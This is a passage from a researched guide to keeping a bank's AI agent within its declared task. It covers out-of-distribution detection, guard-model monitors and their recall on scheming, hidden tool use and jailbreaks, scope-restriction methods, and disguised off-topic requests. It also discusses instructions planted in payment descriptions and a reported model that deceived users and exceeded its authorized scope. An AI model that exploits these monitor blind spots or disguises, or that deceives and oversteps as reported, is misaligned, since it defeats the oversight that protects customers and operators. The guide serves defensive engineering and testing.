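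Part of their argument is that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. In one example, a network labels 94% of a set of small photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 80%, 55% and 38% as the researchers brighten the photographs in three steps. There is no clear step at which the photographs become out-of-distribution, but comparing the outputs with the correct labels shows which ones are wrong.

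The team then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew where each image came from. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar ones and counted the errors the detector stopped for two networks. Some unfamiliar collections showed new subjects, some contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and some contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. With new subjects, where the network's answer is bound to be wrong, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of errors in most experiments. The missed errors were all on familiar images. With altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the networks had labelled correctly.

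The share of missed errors would be much higher in a service where unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose the bank's agent receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 fall outside the range. It gets all 100 of those wrong, and 3% of the 9,900 inside the range. A perfect gate would miss 297 of the 397 errors, or about three quarters.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the one that caught the largest share of errors, Outside-the-Box, was not the best at catching unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one.

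### Why a classifier can miss new kinds of input

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a different objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They accept that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be worthwhile, but argue that a classifier trained only on known classes is the wrong tool for it.

Their example is a classifier that separates cats from dogs. Training rewards it only for using features that differ between the two animals. If an airplane has a feature that the classifier associates with dogs, the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence, even though the airplane looks like neither animal. The high confidence means only that "dog" fits better than "cat".

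The team produced this kind of failure in a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which classified 95% of those images correctly. Its embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped with its embeddings of cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

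Larger models did better but still accepted many unfamiliar inputs. The team tested 14 of them on the ImageNet photograph collection and three outside collections. With thresholds set to accept 95% of the familiar images, scores based on the classifier's outputs, including softmax and energy, had average leak rates above 60%. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, did worse, accepting at least 95% of sentence pairs taken from image captions at the same threshold. But a high leak rate isn't always harmful, as Guérin and colleagues would point out. Those pairs pose the same task that BART was trained on, so it may have answered many of them correctly.

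A better formula for the score might not help much. Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on embeddings of both familiar and outside images, which gave it information that a real detector lacks. Even with the largest model, its AUROC on the hardest collection was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this error irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might reduce it somewhat. Real detectors did even worse because they lacked the information needed to choose the right features. Choosing the most useful features raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average, but the best features for one outside collection worked badly on others.

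Adding a class for "anything else" helps only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system later receives. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It put bottles and cans in the "other" class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

A classifier that sorts requests into the bank's three supported tasks has the same weakness as the cat and dog classifier. It may learn that "charge" signals a fee question, then confidently accept "Can I charge my phone at your branch?" Li and colleagues found that broad pretraining generally helps, so the bank would do better with embeddings from a broadly trained language model.

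### When rejecting a harmless input is justified

An OOD detector should reject untested kinds of input, even if the model could have handled them, because accepting them would take the system beyond the evidence in its safety case. Developers who think this loses too many correct answers can test the system under those conditions and, if the results are good, widen the envelope.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) shows the harm this can do. Their network finds the runway in images taken during landing, and it was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated test images. They added three monitors, separately and together. The table gives the results as shares of all the images.

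| Monitor | What it checks | Wrong outputs stopped | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | The aircraft's position and angle | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | Brightness and three other image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Model scope | Values inside the network | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three | | 9.7% | 31.1% |

The envelope monitor rejected images taken from positions where the designers never intended the network to work. The network was right about more than three quarters of these images, so the monitor looks wasteful next to the one that checks for signs of failure inside the network, if we count only the errors each one stops. Dario and colleagues argue that such images should not reach the network, even if it would sometimes find the runway.

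The model-scope monitor also did badly when the images themselves changed. With heavy artificial noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and this monitor stopped errors on only 4.7% of images. The OOD monitor rejected all of them. A monitor that relies on a network's internal values can fail along with the network, so it can't replace a check on the input. All three monitors together still missed about half of the errors on the ordinary test images, and the researchers consider the number of wrongly rejected images too high for a safety-critical system.

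The reply also covers only inputs outside the envelope. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car that reads European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside its ODD, so rejecting it is consistent with the safety case. A rare European sign may look just as unfamiliar, but rejecting it is a fault in the system, because the developers have said the car can deal with European signs. The car may also misread a sign because of a gap in what the model learned, and a detector of unfamiliar images may not flag the error.

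### Marks that detectors overlook

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify skin lesions using images without ink marks or colour charts, then tested 40 detection methods on images that contained them. Most methods were better at detecting marks whose colour resembled the lesion. For example, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink, which was closer to the lesions' colour, than for black. This is an exception to developers' usual assumption that the less an input resembles the training data, the easier it is to detect.

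Across the skin images, methods that used the model's hidden layers had an average AUROC 7.1 points lower for marks of a dissimilar colour than for marks of a similar colour. The drop was 1.5 points for methods that used the model's outputs or the layer just before them. The best method using hidden layers was still more accurate than any in the second group, with an AUROC of at least 0.95 for both kinds of colour on the original colour charts, where no method in the second group exceeded 0.77.

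The researchers recoloured the charts to check that colour was responsible, and the pattern remained. In another test, they added small squares to chest X-rays. Bright squares were easier to detect with models trained on ordinary X-rays, where the heart is bright. When they darkened the hearts and retrained the models, dark squares became easier to detect.

Their explanation is that Mahalanobis distance discounts directions in which familiar embeddings already vary a lot. Changes in the marks' colour tended to lie along those directions, so even a large change added little to the score. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods. Varying the colours at random during training had mixed results. The missed marks also lowered the classifier's accuracy, by 20 points for purple ink and 9 for black.

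The experiments used only images, but a text detector could have a similar blind spot. If its embeddings mostly reflect the customer's question, it might miss an instruction that a fraudster planted in a payment description. The bank can check this by placing the same instruction in the customer's message, a payment description and a merchant's name, then comparing how often the detector catches it in each place.

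### The MOOD benchmark

Detection of unforeseen failures is hard to test on language models because nobody outside the developer knows what a model was trained on. The 2026 preprint *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* gives this as its reason for using image classifiers. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) instead trained their own monitors on restricted data in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, which presents their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

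They started with guard models, which are classifiers that estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Unlike a gate, a guard model can assess the assistant's answers as well as the user's requests. The team trained its guard models on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, from which it had excluded seven kinds of failure. The original training data of the underlying language models probably included such behaviour, but the guard models had no labelled examples of it.

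To check the exclusion, the researchers used another language model to search the training data for each kind of failure. It found few matches for most kinds, but flagged 7.8% of the guard model's training conversations as examples of controlling the user. The researchers attribute most of the matches to mistakes by the checking model. If some were real, the results for controlling behaviour are too favourable.

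The team tested four types of detector alongside the guard models:

- An ensemble of five guard models, which uses the highest of their five scores. The idea is that they may disagree about unfamiliar conversations.
- Perplexity, from a language model trained on the safe conversations.
- Mahalanobis distance, from the guard model's last hidden layer.
- A language model trained to follow instructions, which rates its own uncertainty about whether the conversation is acceptable.

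For the last three, they multiplied the detector's score by a weight and added it to the guard model's score. They chose the largest weight that didn't reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so the choice didn't depend on the seven new kinds of failure. They then set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B.

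| Failure | What the assistant does | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised to get past its training | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | Says that a failed or impossible action succeeded | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | Secretly takes actions such as emailing private data | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
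| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | Plans harm while trying to avoid notice | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | Tries to control what the user does | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven new kinds | | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | Gives harmful answers like those in the training data | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
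| Average of all eight sets | | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The guard model's high recall on familiar unsafe conversations did not predict how well it would handle new kinds. In Feng and colleagues' reported averages, which include the familiar set, the uncertainty ratings raised recall from 38.8% to 41.2%, and perplexity alone raised it to 43.1%. The ensemble lowered it to 37.1%, because its five members mostly made the same mistakes.

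The detectors provide a modest gain. Allowing the guard model to flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1% raised its average recall over the eight sets to 44.1% without any detector. A developer who can tolerate twice as many false alarms could therefore get most of the benefit by lowering the guard model's threshold.

Feng and colleagues also report that detectors helped more than using a guard model with 20 times the parameters, based on a comparison within the Qwen2.5 family. With both detectors, the 1.5-billion-parameter guard model's average recall over the eight sets rose from 29.3% to 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. The result did not hold for Gemma 2, where the smallest model with both detectors had 34.8% recall and a guard model about 13 times its size had 40.4%. Detectors can match a larger guard model with less compute, but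 developers would have to check this for their own models.

The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to conversations like those in training. When the team translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut this to 7.6%, with little change in recall. At the bank, Swahili is outside the envelope, so the gate should reject it anyway. A chatbot for users worldwide would wrongly flag many of their conversations until its developers found every such group and added conversations from it to the reference data.

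The same detector that flagged nearly all the Swahili conversations flagged only 1.8% of those with insecure code. A change of language affects every word, while a security hole may be in one line. Perplexity has a related weakness because it averages over the whole conversation. In one MOOD example, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator. Only a few tokens are surprising, so they hardly affect the average.

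More varied training data helped with some failures but not others. When the researchers trained a guard model on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested it on the remaining one, recall was 81.6% for scheming but 1.9% for insecure code.

Even the best combination missed an average of about 61% of the unforeseen failures, and nearly all of them in three of the seven categories. These monitors used models from 2024, and recall generally rose with model size, so current ones may do better. But a safety case can't rely on a monitor to catch a failure just because the failure is new. It needs protections that work even when a failure goes undetected, such as the bank's €50 limit on refunds.

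### A test procedure for the bank's gate

The bank should test the gate at the exact threshold it will use, with separate sets of inputs:

1. **Near outside requests.** These resemble the supported tasks, such as questions about overdrafts or requests to refund a shop purchase.
2. **Distant outside requests.** Examples are recipes, poems and programming questions. *probly* (2026) likewise reports separate results for near and distant images.
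3. **Disguised outside requests.** Some should use the wording of a fee question to ask for something else. Others should hide an instruction in a payment description or encode it.
4. **Unusual inside requests.** Dictated, misspelled and paraphrased messages show whether the gate rejects customers it should serve.
5. **Ordinary inside requests with known correct answers.** These show how many of the agent's errors the gate leaves in place.

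For the test sets of out-of-range requests, testers should pass every request the detector accepts to a copy of the agent that can't move real money, and record what the agent does. Wrongly accepting a request with a hidden instruction that triggers a refund matters much more than accepting one that makes the agent write a poem, even if the refund case is rare.

The bank should report each leak rate with a confidence interval. When the gate accepts a share *p* of *n* requests, the Wilson interval is

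(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²))/(1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here are some invented results.

| Set | Requests | Accepted | Leak rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 400 | 40 | 10% | 7.4–13.3% |
| Distant | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0–0.4% |
| Disguised | 100 | 60 | 60% | 50–69% |

Pooling the sets would give a leak rate of 6.7%, which doesn't describe any of them. Testers could reduce that rate to 1% by adding another 8,500 distant requests, without improving the gate.

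The formula assumes that the requests are independent. If the testers wrote 20 versions of each of five tricks, the gate may accept or reject most versions of a trick together, so 100 requests give much less information than the table suggests. The testers can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole tricks, but five are too few for a reliable interval. They would learn more from 50 tricks with two versions each.

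For ordinary requests inside the envelope, the bank can use the measures that Dario and colleagues applied to runway images. Suppose the agent would get 60 of 2,000 requests wrong, and the gate rejects three of those along with 17 that the agent would get right. The safety gain, the share of all requests where the gate stops an error, is 0.15%. The residual hazard, the share where an error gets through, is 2.85%. The availability cost, the share where the gate blocks a correct answer, is 0.85%. The gate is within its 1% budget, but it stops only three of the 60 errors. The bank has to reduce the rest by improving the agent, or show that it can tolerate them.

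The last test should use a final set that nobody has used to build the gate, choose its threshold or compare detectors. Otherwise luck will make the result look too good. If the bank tries 20 detectors that all have a true leak rate of 10%, and tests each on a different sample of 400 requests, the best will typically appear to leak only about 7%. Hodge and colleagues say that independent testers should verify a model before deployment, and these testers could also write the bank's final set. They should include tricks and topics that the developers have never seen, and check the development data for near copies of their requests. If the gate fails and the developers use the results to fix it, that set becomes development data and the testers must write a new one.

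## Keeping a general-purpose model within a declared task

The bank could keep its agent to its three tasks with a gate that scores each request. It could also write the limit into the model's instructions, train the model to refuse all other tasks, or withhold the tools those tasks would need. The table compares five places to enforce a limit.

| Place | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
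| System prompt | Standing instructions name the supported tasks and tell the model to refuse others | Later text in the context can outweigh the instructions |
| Separate filter | Another program accepts or rejects a request before the model acts | It can miss disguised requests, and it checks only the text that passes through it |
| Fine-tuned refusal | Further training teaches the model to decline outside requests | The model may learn to refuse only the kinds in its training examples |
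| Altered internal representations | Developers change the model's hidden-layer values so that it doesn't answer outside requests | The result depends heavily on the settings |
| Permissions outside the model | Servers carry out only certain actions, within fixed limits | The agent can still misuse the actions that remain |

A bank that rents its model can use a system prompt, a filter and permissions with any provider. It can fine-tune the model only if the provider offers that, and it can change the model's internal values only if it has access to the model itself.

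### Training small models to refuse

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compares all of these except permissions. In one experiment, the model had to carry out six categories of task, including summarizing articles and judging whether a review is positive. The training examples of requests to reject were maths problems and exercises in working out the result of a described function. The researchers also tested the model on question answering and on general requests, such as for recipes, neither of which appeared in training.

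They tried five basic methods:

- **System prompt.** It names the supported tasks and tells the model to answer anything else with "I cannot answer that." The other methods used this prompt too.
- **Fine-tuning.** The model trains on correct answers to supported requests and on the refusal sentence for the rest.
- **Preference training.** The model sees an answer and a refusal for each request, and learns to prefer the right one.
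- **Circuit breakers.** Training keeps the hidden-layer values for supported requests close to the originals. For rejected requests, it pushes the values at right angles to the originals, so the model can no longer write a coherent answer.
- **Probe.** A small network reads values from every layer of the unchanged model and decides whether it should answer. This is a separate filter, much like the trained readout used as a detector score.

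The task score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and measures accuracy or, for written answers, overlap with a reference text.

| Method | Supported requests rejected | Maths and function tasks rejected | Unseen kinds rejected | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% | 0.46 |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% | 0.21 |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 0.25 |
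| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% | 0.46 |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% | – |

Fine-tuning did worse than the system prompt alone on unseen kinds of request, probably because the rejection examples were so narrow. The rules "refuse maths and function tasks" and "refuse everything except these six categories" fit those examples equally well, but only the second covers recipes. Adding poems, travel questions and medical questions to the rejection examples would turn the narrow rule into a long list, so the model would be more likely to learn the general one. When Yunis and colleagues added more kinds of rejection example in another experiment, fine-tuning improved greatly. Circuit breakers had their advantage when there were few kinds. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, since most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples.

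The probe's 91% has to be weighed against the 19% of supported requests it also rejected. The researchers didn't set the methods to a common false rejection rate, so the table can't show which would be best within the bank's 1% limit on false rejections. The results also varied a lot, by 23 points either side of 79% for circuit breakers. In a second experiment, with maths and function exercises as the supported tasks, circuit breakers rejected 96% of unseen kinds of request, the probe 93%, fine-tuning 52% and the system prompt 28%.

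Circuit breakers held up better than the other methods against prompts written to get around them, possibly because they changed the model's internal values throughout the input, whereas fine-tuning changed them only near the end. But a small difference in the number of training steps could drastically change how well circuit breakers worked, and the best layers to alter differed between models. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe if varied examples of requests to reject are available. The bank has plenty of these, because its staff handle many other kinds of request.

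The main table reports results for Mistral-7B, a model from 2023. The study's other models date from 2024 and have at most eight billion parameters. Larger models in the Llama family did better than smaller ones, and the prompt was only two sentences long, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a current model would follow a detailed prompt.

### Off-topic requests to larger models

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested larger models with much fuller prompts in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 agents, including a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler. Each prompt sets out the agent's role, what it may and may not do, how to resist attempts to override its instructions, and what to say when it declines.

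Each agent received 50 supported questions per language, which ChatGPT wrote and three people checked. The off-topic questions were 3,351 factual exam questions. The researchers used them both as written and after another model had disguised them as requests the agent might support. For example, one school maths question became a request for the medical scheduler to convert a patient's "mixed-number transaction" to an improper fraction as part of a compliance audit.

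The table gives the English results for nine of the models.

| Model | Supported questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
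| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

A good system prompt was therefore nearly enough for two of the 2025 models and almost useless against disguised questions for Llama. For Qwen-3 235B, Llama-3.3 70B and Gemma-3 27B together, the share of off-topic questions answered rose from 12% to 83% when the questions were in disguise. (The paper gives the higher figure as 71%, which is the size of the rise.)

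Lei and colleagues combine the three rates into one score, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average refusal rate. Mistral scores higher than Qwen-3 235B (80.0 versus 77.8), but it refuses 27% of supported questions, compared with only 1% for Qwen. A bank that cares about serving its customers might reasonably choose Qwen and add a filter.

The researchers also tried adding a reminder after each user message, telling the model to disregard the text above and return to its system prompt. Llama then refused 85% of disguised questions and still accepted 98% of supported ones. But with the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted only 57% of supported questions, down from 97%, so developers can't assume that a fix for one model will work for another.

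Activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a hidden layer while the model runs, was less successful. It raised the refusal rate for disguised questions from 66% to 74% in a bank assistant built on Phi-4, but only from 0% to 6% in one built on Ministral 8B.

Refusals can also weaken during a conversation. In a test with a human resources agent, each model first answered a disguised question that was known to get past it. Llama's refusal rate for plain questions then fell from 99.6% in a fresh conversation to 53%, and its rate for disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%. The bank should therefore test off-topic requests late in a conversation as well as at the start. In fresh conversations, Llama refused 69% of disguised questions for this agent but averaged 4% across all 21 agents, so an average can be a poor guide to one product.

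The benchmark leaves out the bank's hardest cases, such as questions about overdrafts, which are much closer to the supported tasks than exam questions are.

### Refusing in words and in actions

An agent can also break its limits without writing anything off-topic. *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026) compared what five models refused in chat with what they did when they could call tools. It used 2,304 prompts and concerned unsafe requests, not off-topic ones. A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted its tool calls. In the worst cases, the model's behavior with tools differed from its behavior in chat on 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

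In four of the five models, the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe tool calls in four of the models, so something else about having tools must also contribute. The bank's tests should therefore score the agent's refund calls as well as its replies.

Staying within an assigned task remains difficult for current models. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was also willing to go beyond the original request without checking back. Jain said it had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope and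 reporting its actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). A topic filter would not catch this kind of failure, because the user's request can be legitimate.

### Information that arrives after the first check

Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent about a €30 payment. The request is inside the envelope, so the gate accepts it. The agent then fetches the customer's transactions, and one of them has a description written by the person who received the money. If that description contains an instruction to the agent, the model reads it without the gate checking it first.

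Web pages, files and tool results can also take a task outside the envelope even when no one intends harm. A long account history might push the context past 10,000 tokens, beyond which the bank's agent may not issue refunds. A search tool might return nothing, or return a page in Portuguese.

The bank therefore needs checks at two further points. When a tool returns data, software can confirm that amounts are numbers, date fields contain dates and the total length is within the limit. It can also remove text the agent doesn't need, such as payment descriptions when the question is about a fee. Before executing a tool call, the server can check it against current records. A refund that was valid when the customer asked may be invalid two minutes later because a member of staff has already paid it.

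An agent that browses the web is harder to protect because web pages have no fixed format to check, and the agent usually needs to read their free text. It is safer to limit what the agent can do after reading that text.

### A proposal with three layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) organizes such checks by when the information they require becomes available. Its example is a care-home robot that a caregiver sends to visit three residents.

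Before the robot observes anything, the request layer checks whether the plan matches the caregiver's intention and follows the rules, such as not scheduling visits during rest periods. The world-state layer then uses sensor data to decide whether current conditions are inside the ODD. If a room is closed for a clinical procedure, this layer blocks the visit to that room. The execution layer monitors the robot as it moves and stops it if a resident steps into its path. The later layers also report problems back to the request layer, which can produce a new plan if, for example, someone has moved the furniture in a room.

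Their ODD has five parts. They adapt the first three from existing ODDs and add governance and social context for agents that work inside institutions. The table includes rough equivalents for the bank.

| Part | Example for the robot | Equivalent for the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Furniture and obstacles | Which servers and tools are working |
| Perceptual | Light level in a corridor | Whether the account records are complete and current |
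| Contextual | A room closed for a procedure | Whether the account is frozen |
| Governance | Areas that need special authorization | Who may approve a refund, and up to what sum |
| Social | Privacy in residents' rooms | Other people's details in a payment record |

Inside the ODD, the world-state layer also sets the agent's level of autonomy, the tools it may use and how long it may work before a checkpoint. In poor conditions, the layer can restrict any of these without stopping the agent completely.

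Assume-guarantee reasoning connects the layers. Each layer has a contract stating what it assumes and what it then guarantees with a certain probability. The request layer assumes that an authorized person made the request and guarantees that the plan follows the rules. The world-state layer assumes that the plan follows the rules and guarantees that the robot acts only inside the ODD. The execution layer assumes that the robot acts only inside the ODD and guarantees safe movement.

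### Calculating the combined success rate

Suppose the request layer's guarantee holds in 99% of tasks. Among those tasks, the world-state layer's guarantee holds in 98%, and where both hold, the execution layer's holds in 99.5%. The probability that all three hold is

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995 ≈ 0.965

Of 10,000 tasks, 9,900 satisfy the first guarantee, 9,702 also satisfy the second, and about 9,653 satisfy all three. The calculation doesn't assume that the layers fail independently, because each rate covers only tasks that passed the previous stages. Anyone who can test the whole system could count the 9,653 directly, but the separate rates also show the stage at which the other 347 or so failed.

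The combined rate can't exceed the rate of the weakest layer. If the world-state layer's rate fell to 90%, the combined rate would be 88.7%, and perfecting the other two layers could raise it only to 90%. The chance that a task satisfies every guarantee also depends on whether the rates apply to the whole task or to each step. If the combined rate were 96.5% for each step, and steps failed independently, a ten-step task would satisfy every guarantee only 70% of the time.

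If developers know only each layer's success rate over all tasks, they can still conclude that the combined rate is at least the sum of the three rates minus 2. With the same three numbers, this minimum is also 0.965, because the failure rates are small. Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which give a minimum of 0.77. Their assumed conditional rates give a combined rate of 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857.

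The paper's other proposed lower bound adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together. This is actually an upper bound, because it counts a task as safe when all three layers fail. In the paper's example it gives 0.830, while the exact calculation from the same inputs gives 0.826. Developers should not use it in a safety case.

The rates are also hard to measure. Each step of an agent's work depends on the previous ones, so 1,000 steps from 100 conversations provide less evidence than 1,000 independent tests. If one language model supports several layers, the same input can defeat them all. A new model requires new measurements. Bensalem and colleagues accept these limits and describe their formulas as a target for certification, not as certificates developers can use yet.

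### Are three layers necessary?

Bensalem and colleagues argue that an adequate design needs at least three separately certified stages. The request must be checked before the robot starts to act, since physical actions are often irreversible. But nobody can confirm the state of a room before observing it, or the safety of a movement before it begins. They consider each way of merging two stages and conclude that the merged design either breaks one of these requirements or implicitly contains all three stages.

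That last option makes the claim hard to refute, because a single program that checks the request, then the world, then each movement counts as three hidden layers. The argument therefore supports checking at several times, but not necessarily building three components. Separate components are useful for practical reasons, since auditors can test each on its own and a fault in one is less likely to affect the others.

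The argument also fits robots better than it fits the bank. A robot's movement takes seconds, and a person may walk into its path in that time. A refund can be a single database operation in which the server checks the account, the fee and the sum and then pays, so nothing can change in between. The world-state and execution checks can then be one check. The stages can also come in a different order, because the bank can't tell whether a refund is justified until the agent has read the account, and reading it first does little harm if the customer has logged in.

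Three layers may also be too few. Bensalem and colleagues point out that their design doesn't cover messages between agents, which could mislead an agent without containing any forbidden instruction. They suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to an authorized person.

### Simpler guards that engineers can verify

Adding layers doesn't help much if every layer is as hard to verify as the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, propose placing as little trust as possible in the AI and surrounding it with simpler components, called guards. Engineers can understand how a conventional guard operates, so they can verify it by methods that don't work on a neural network.

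A system is "assuredly guarded" if its guards use no AI. An example is an AI-controlled drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can tell where the drone is, and an ordinary guidance system can take over if the drone reaches the boundary. The safety claim then depends on those two systems rather than on how well the AI flies.

A self-driving car is harder to guard in this way. Simple software can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything, but it needs the positions of other cars and pedestrians. Those usually come from a neural network, so if the network is wrong, the guard can be wrong too. Bloomfield and Rushby call such systems "unassuredly guarded".

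The bank's agent has both kinds of guard: the server that enforces the €50 refund limit uses no AI, while the task classifier does.

Sometimes developers can change the job so that a simple guard becomes possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle its own track instead of having it share a road. Similarly, deciding from a conversation whether a bank fee was a mistake takes judgement, but the bank could use an ordinary program to mark certain errors in advance, such as a fee charged twice on the same day. If the refund tool accepted only marked fees, a persuasive customer could not talk the agent into refunding a correct one. Staff would have to handle the more unusual mistakes.

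A crude guard may intervene too often, and every guard adds parts that can fail. The main system also has to account for the guards. If the agent isn't told about the €50 limit, it may promise a customer a €60 payment that the server will then block.

No simple guard can check everything the agent says. It can give a customer the wrong reason for a fee while using only permitted tools and moving no money. For explanations, the safety case has to rely on measured error rates and on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

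Several imperfect guards can be useful together. Nuclear plants typically have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that acts if the plant approaches its limits, and a shutdown system. The safety case relies on the shutdown system, and the limitation system reduces how often the shutdown system has to act.

Multiplying the failure rates of such layers gives the rate at which they all fail together only if their failures are independent. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would then both fail once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation simplistic, because some situations are hard for every system and nobody can feasibly test for independence at such low rates. At the bank, a planted instruction that looks like an ordinary note about a fee could get past both the filter and the model.

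### Deliberate evasion

Refusal rates on ordinary traffic can't be used to set an upper limit on how often people succeed when they deliberately try to get around a restriction, because a random sample of that traffic may contain none of their methods.

Tests with disguised requests are more informative, but they cover only the disguises the testers used. Lei and colleagues say that a high score on their benchmark is necessary but not sufficient. By transforming a request further, they got ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to act outside their assigned roles.

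Permissions can limit the damage even when every refusal fails. The bank's €50 limit applies to each conversation, so alone it would let someone collect €1,000 in 20 conversations. But the tool refunds only fees, and only to the account that paid them. If the server also records each refund and never refunds the same fee twice, a customer who defeats every other check can recover no more than the fees they have paid.

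## Responding when inputs leave the envelope or drift

When a check finds a request or condition outside the envelope, the system needs a fallback. The bank has six to choose from, and each is safe only in some circumstances.

| Fallback | When it suits the bank's agent | When it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | A customer asks for a poem | A customer reports a stolen card and isn't told whom to call |
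| Ask for clarification | "Why this charge?", when the account shows three | The customer is rewording a refused request, and the question hints at what would get through |
| Hand over to a person | A customer asks about a fee in Portuguese | Nobody is on duty |
| Switch to a narrower system | The model is unavailable, so a fixed menu shows the fee rules | Nobody has tested the menu with this type of account |
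| Withdraw permissions | A long conversation passes 10,000 tokens, so the agent can explain fees but not refund them | The agent doesn't know and promises a refund |
| Stop | The provider has replaced the model without notice | The agent is halfway through a task |

A fallback has to work in the conditions that trigger it. When the agent stops because some account records are missing, handing the customer to a person won't help if staff see the same incomplete records. When the agent asks for clarification, the gate should check the reply as a new request, and the bank should have a person take over after a set number of attempts.

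### The minimal risk condition and half-finished tasks

In automated driving, the fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, which SAE's J3016 standard defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A hard shoulder is usually a safer place to stop than a motorway lane, but a car with failed steering may have to stop in its lane.

The vehicle also needs time to become safe again. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer, gives the example of a car that is following another when rain begins. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in kilometres per hour, which is 50 metres at 100 km/h. That distance is too short on a wet road, even for a car whose ODD includes rain. If the car now needs 80 metres and drives 10 km/h slower than the one ahead,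 widening the gap takes about 11 seconds. The paper sets limits on this recovery time and on the braking capacity the car needs in case the one ahead brakes hard. These limits determine whether the car can keep driving or must begin a minimum risk manoeuvre.

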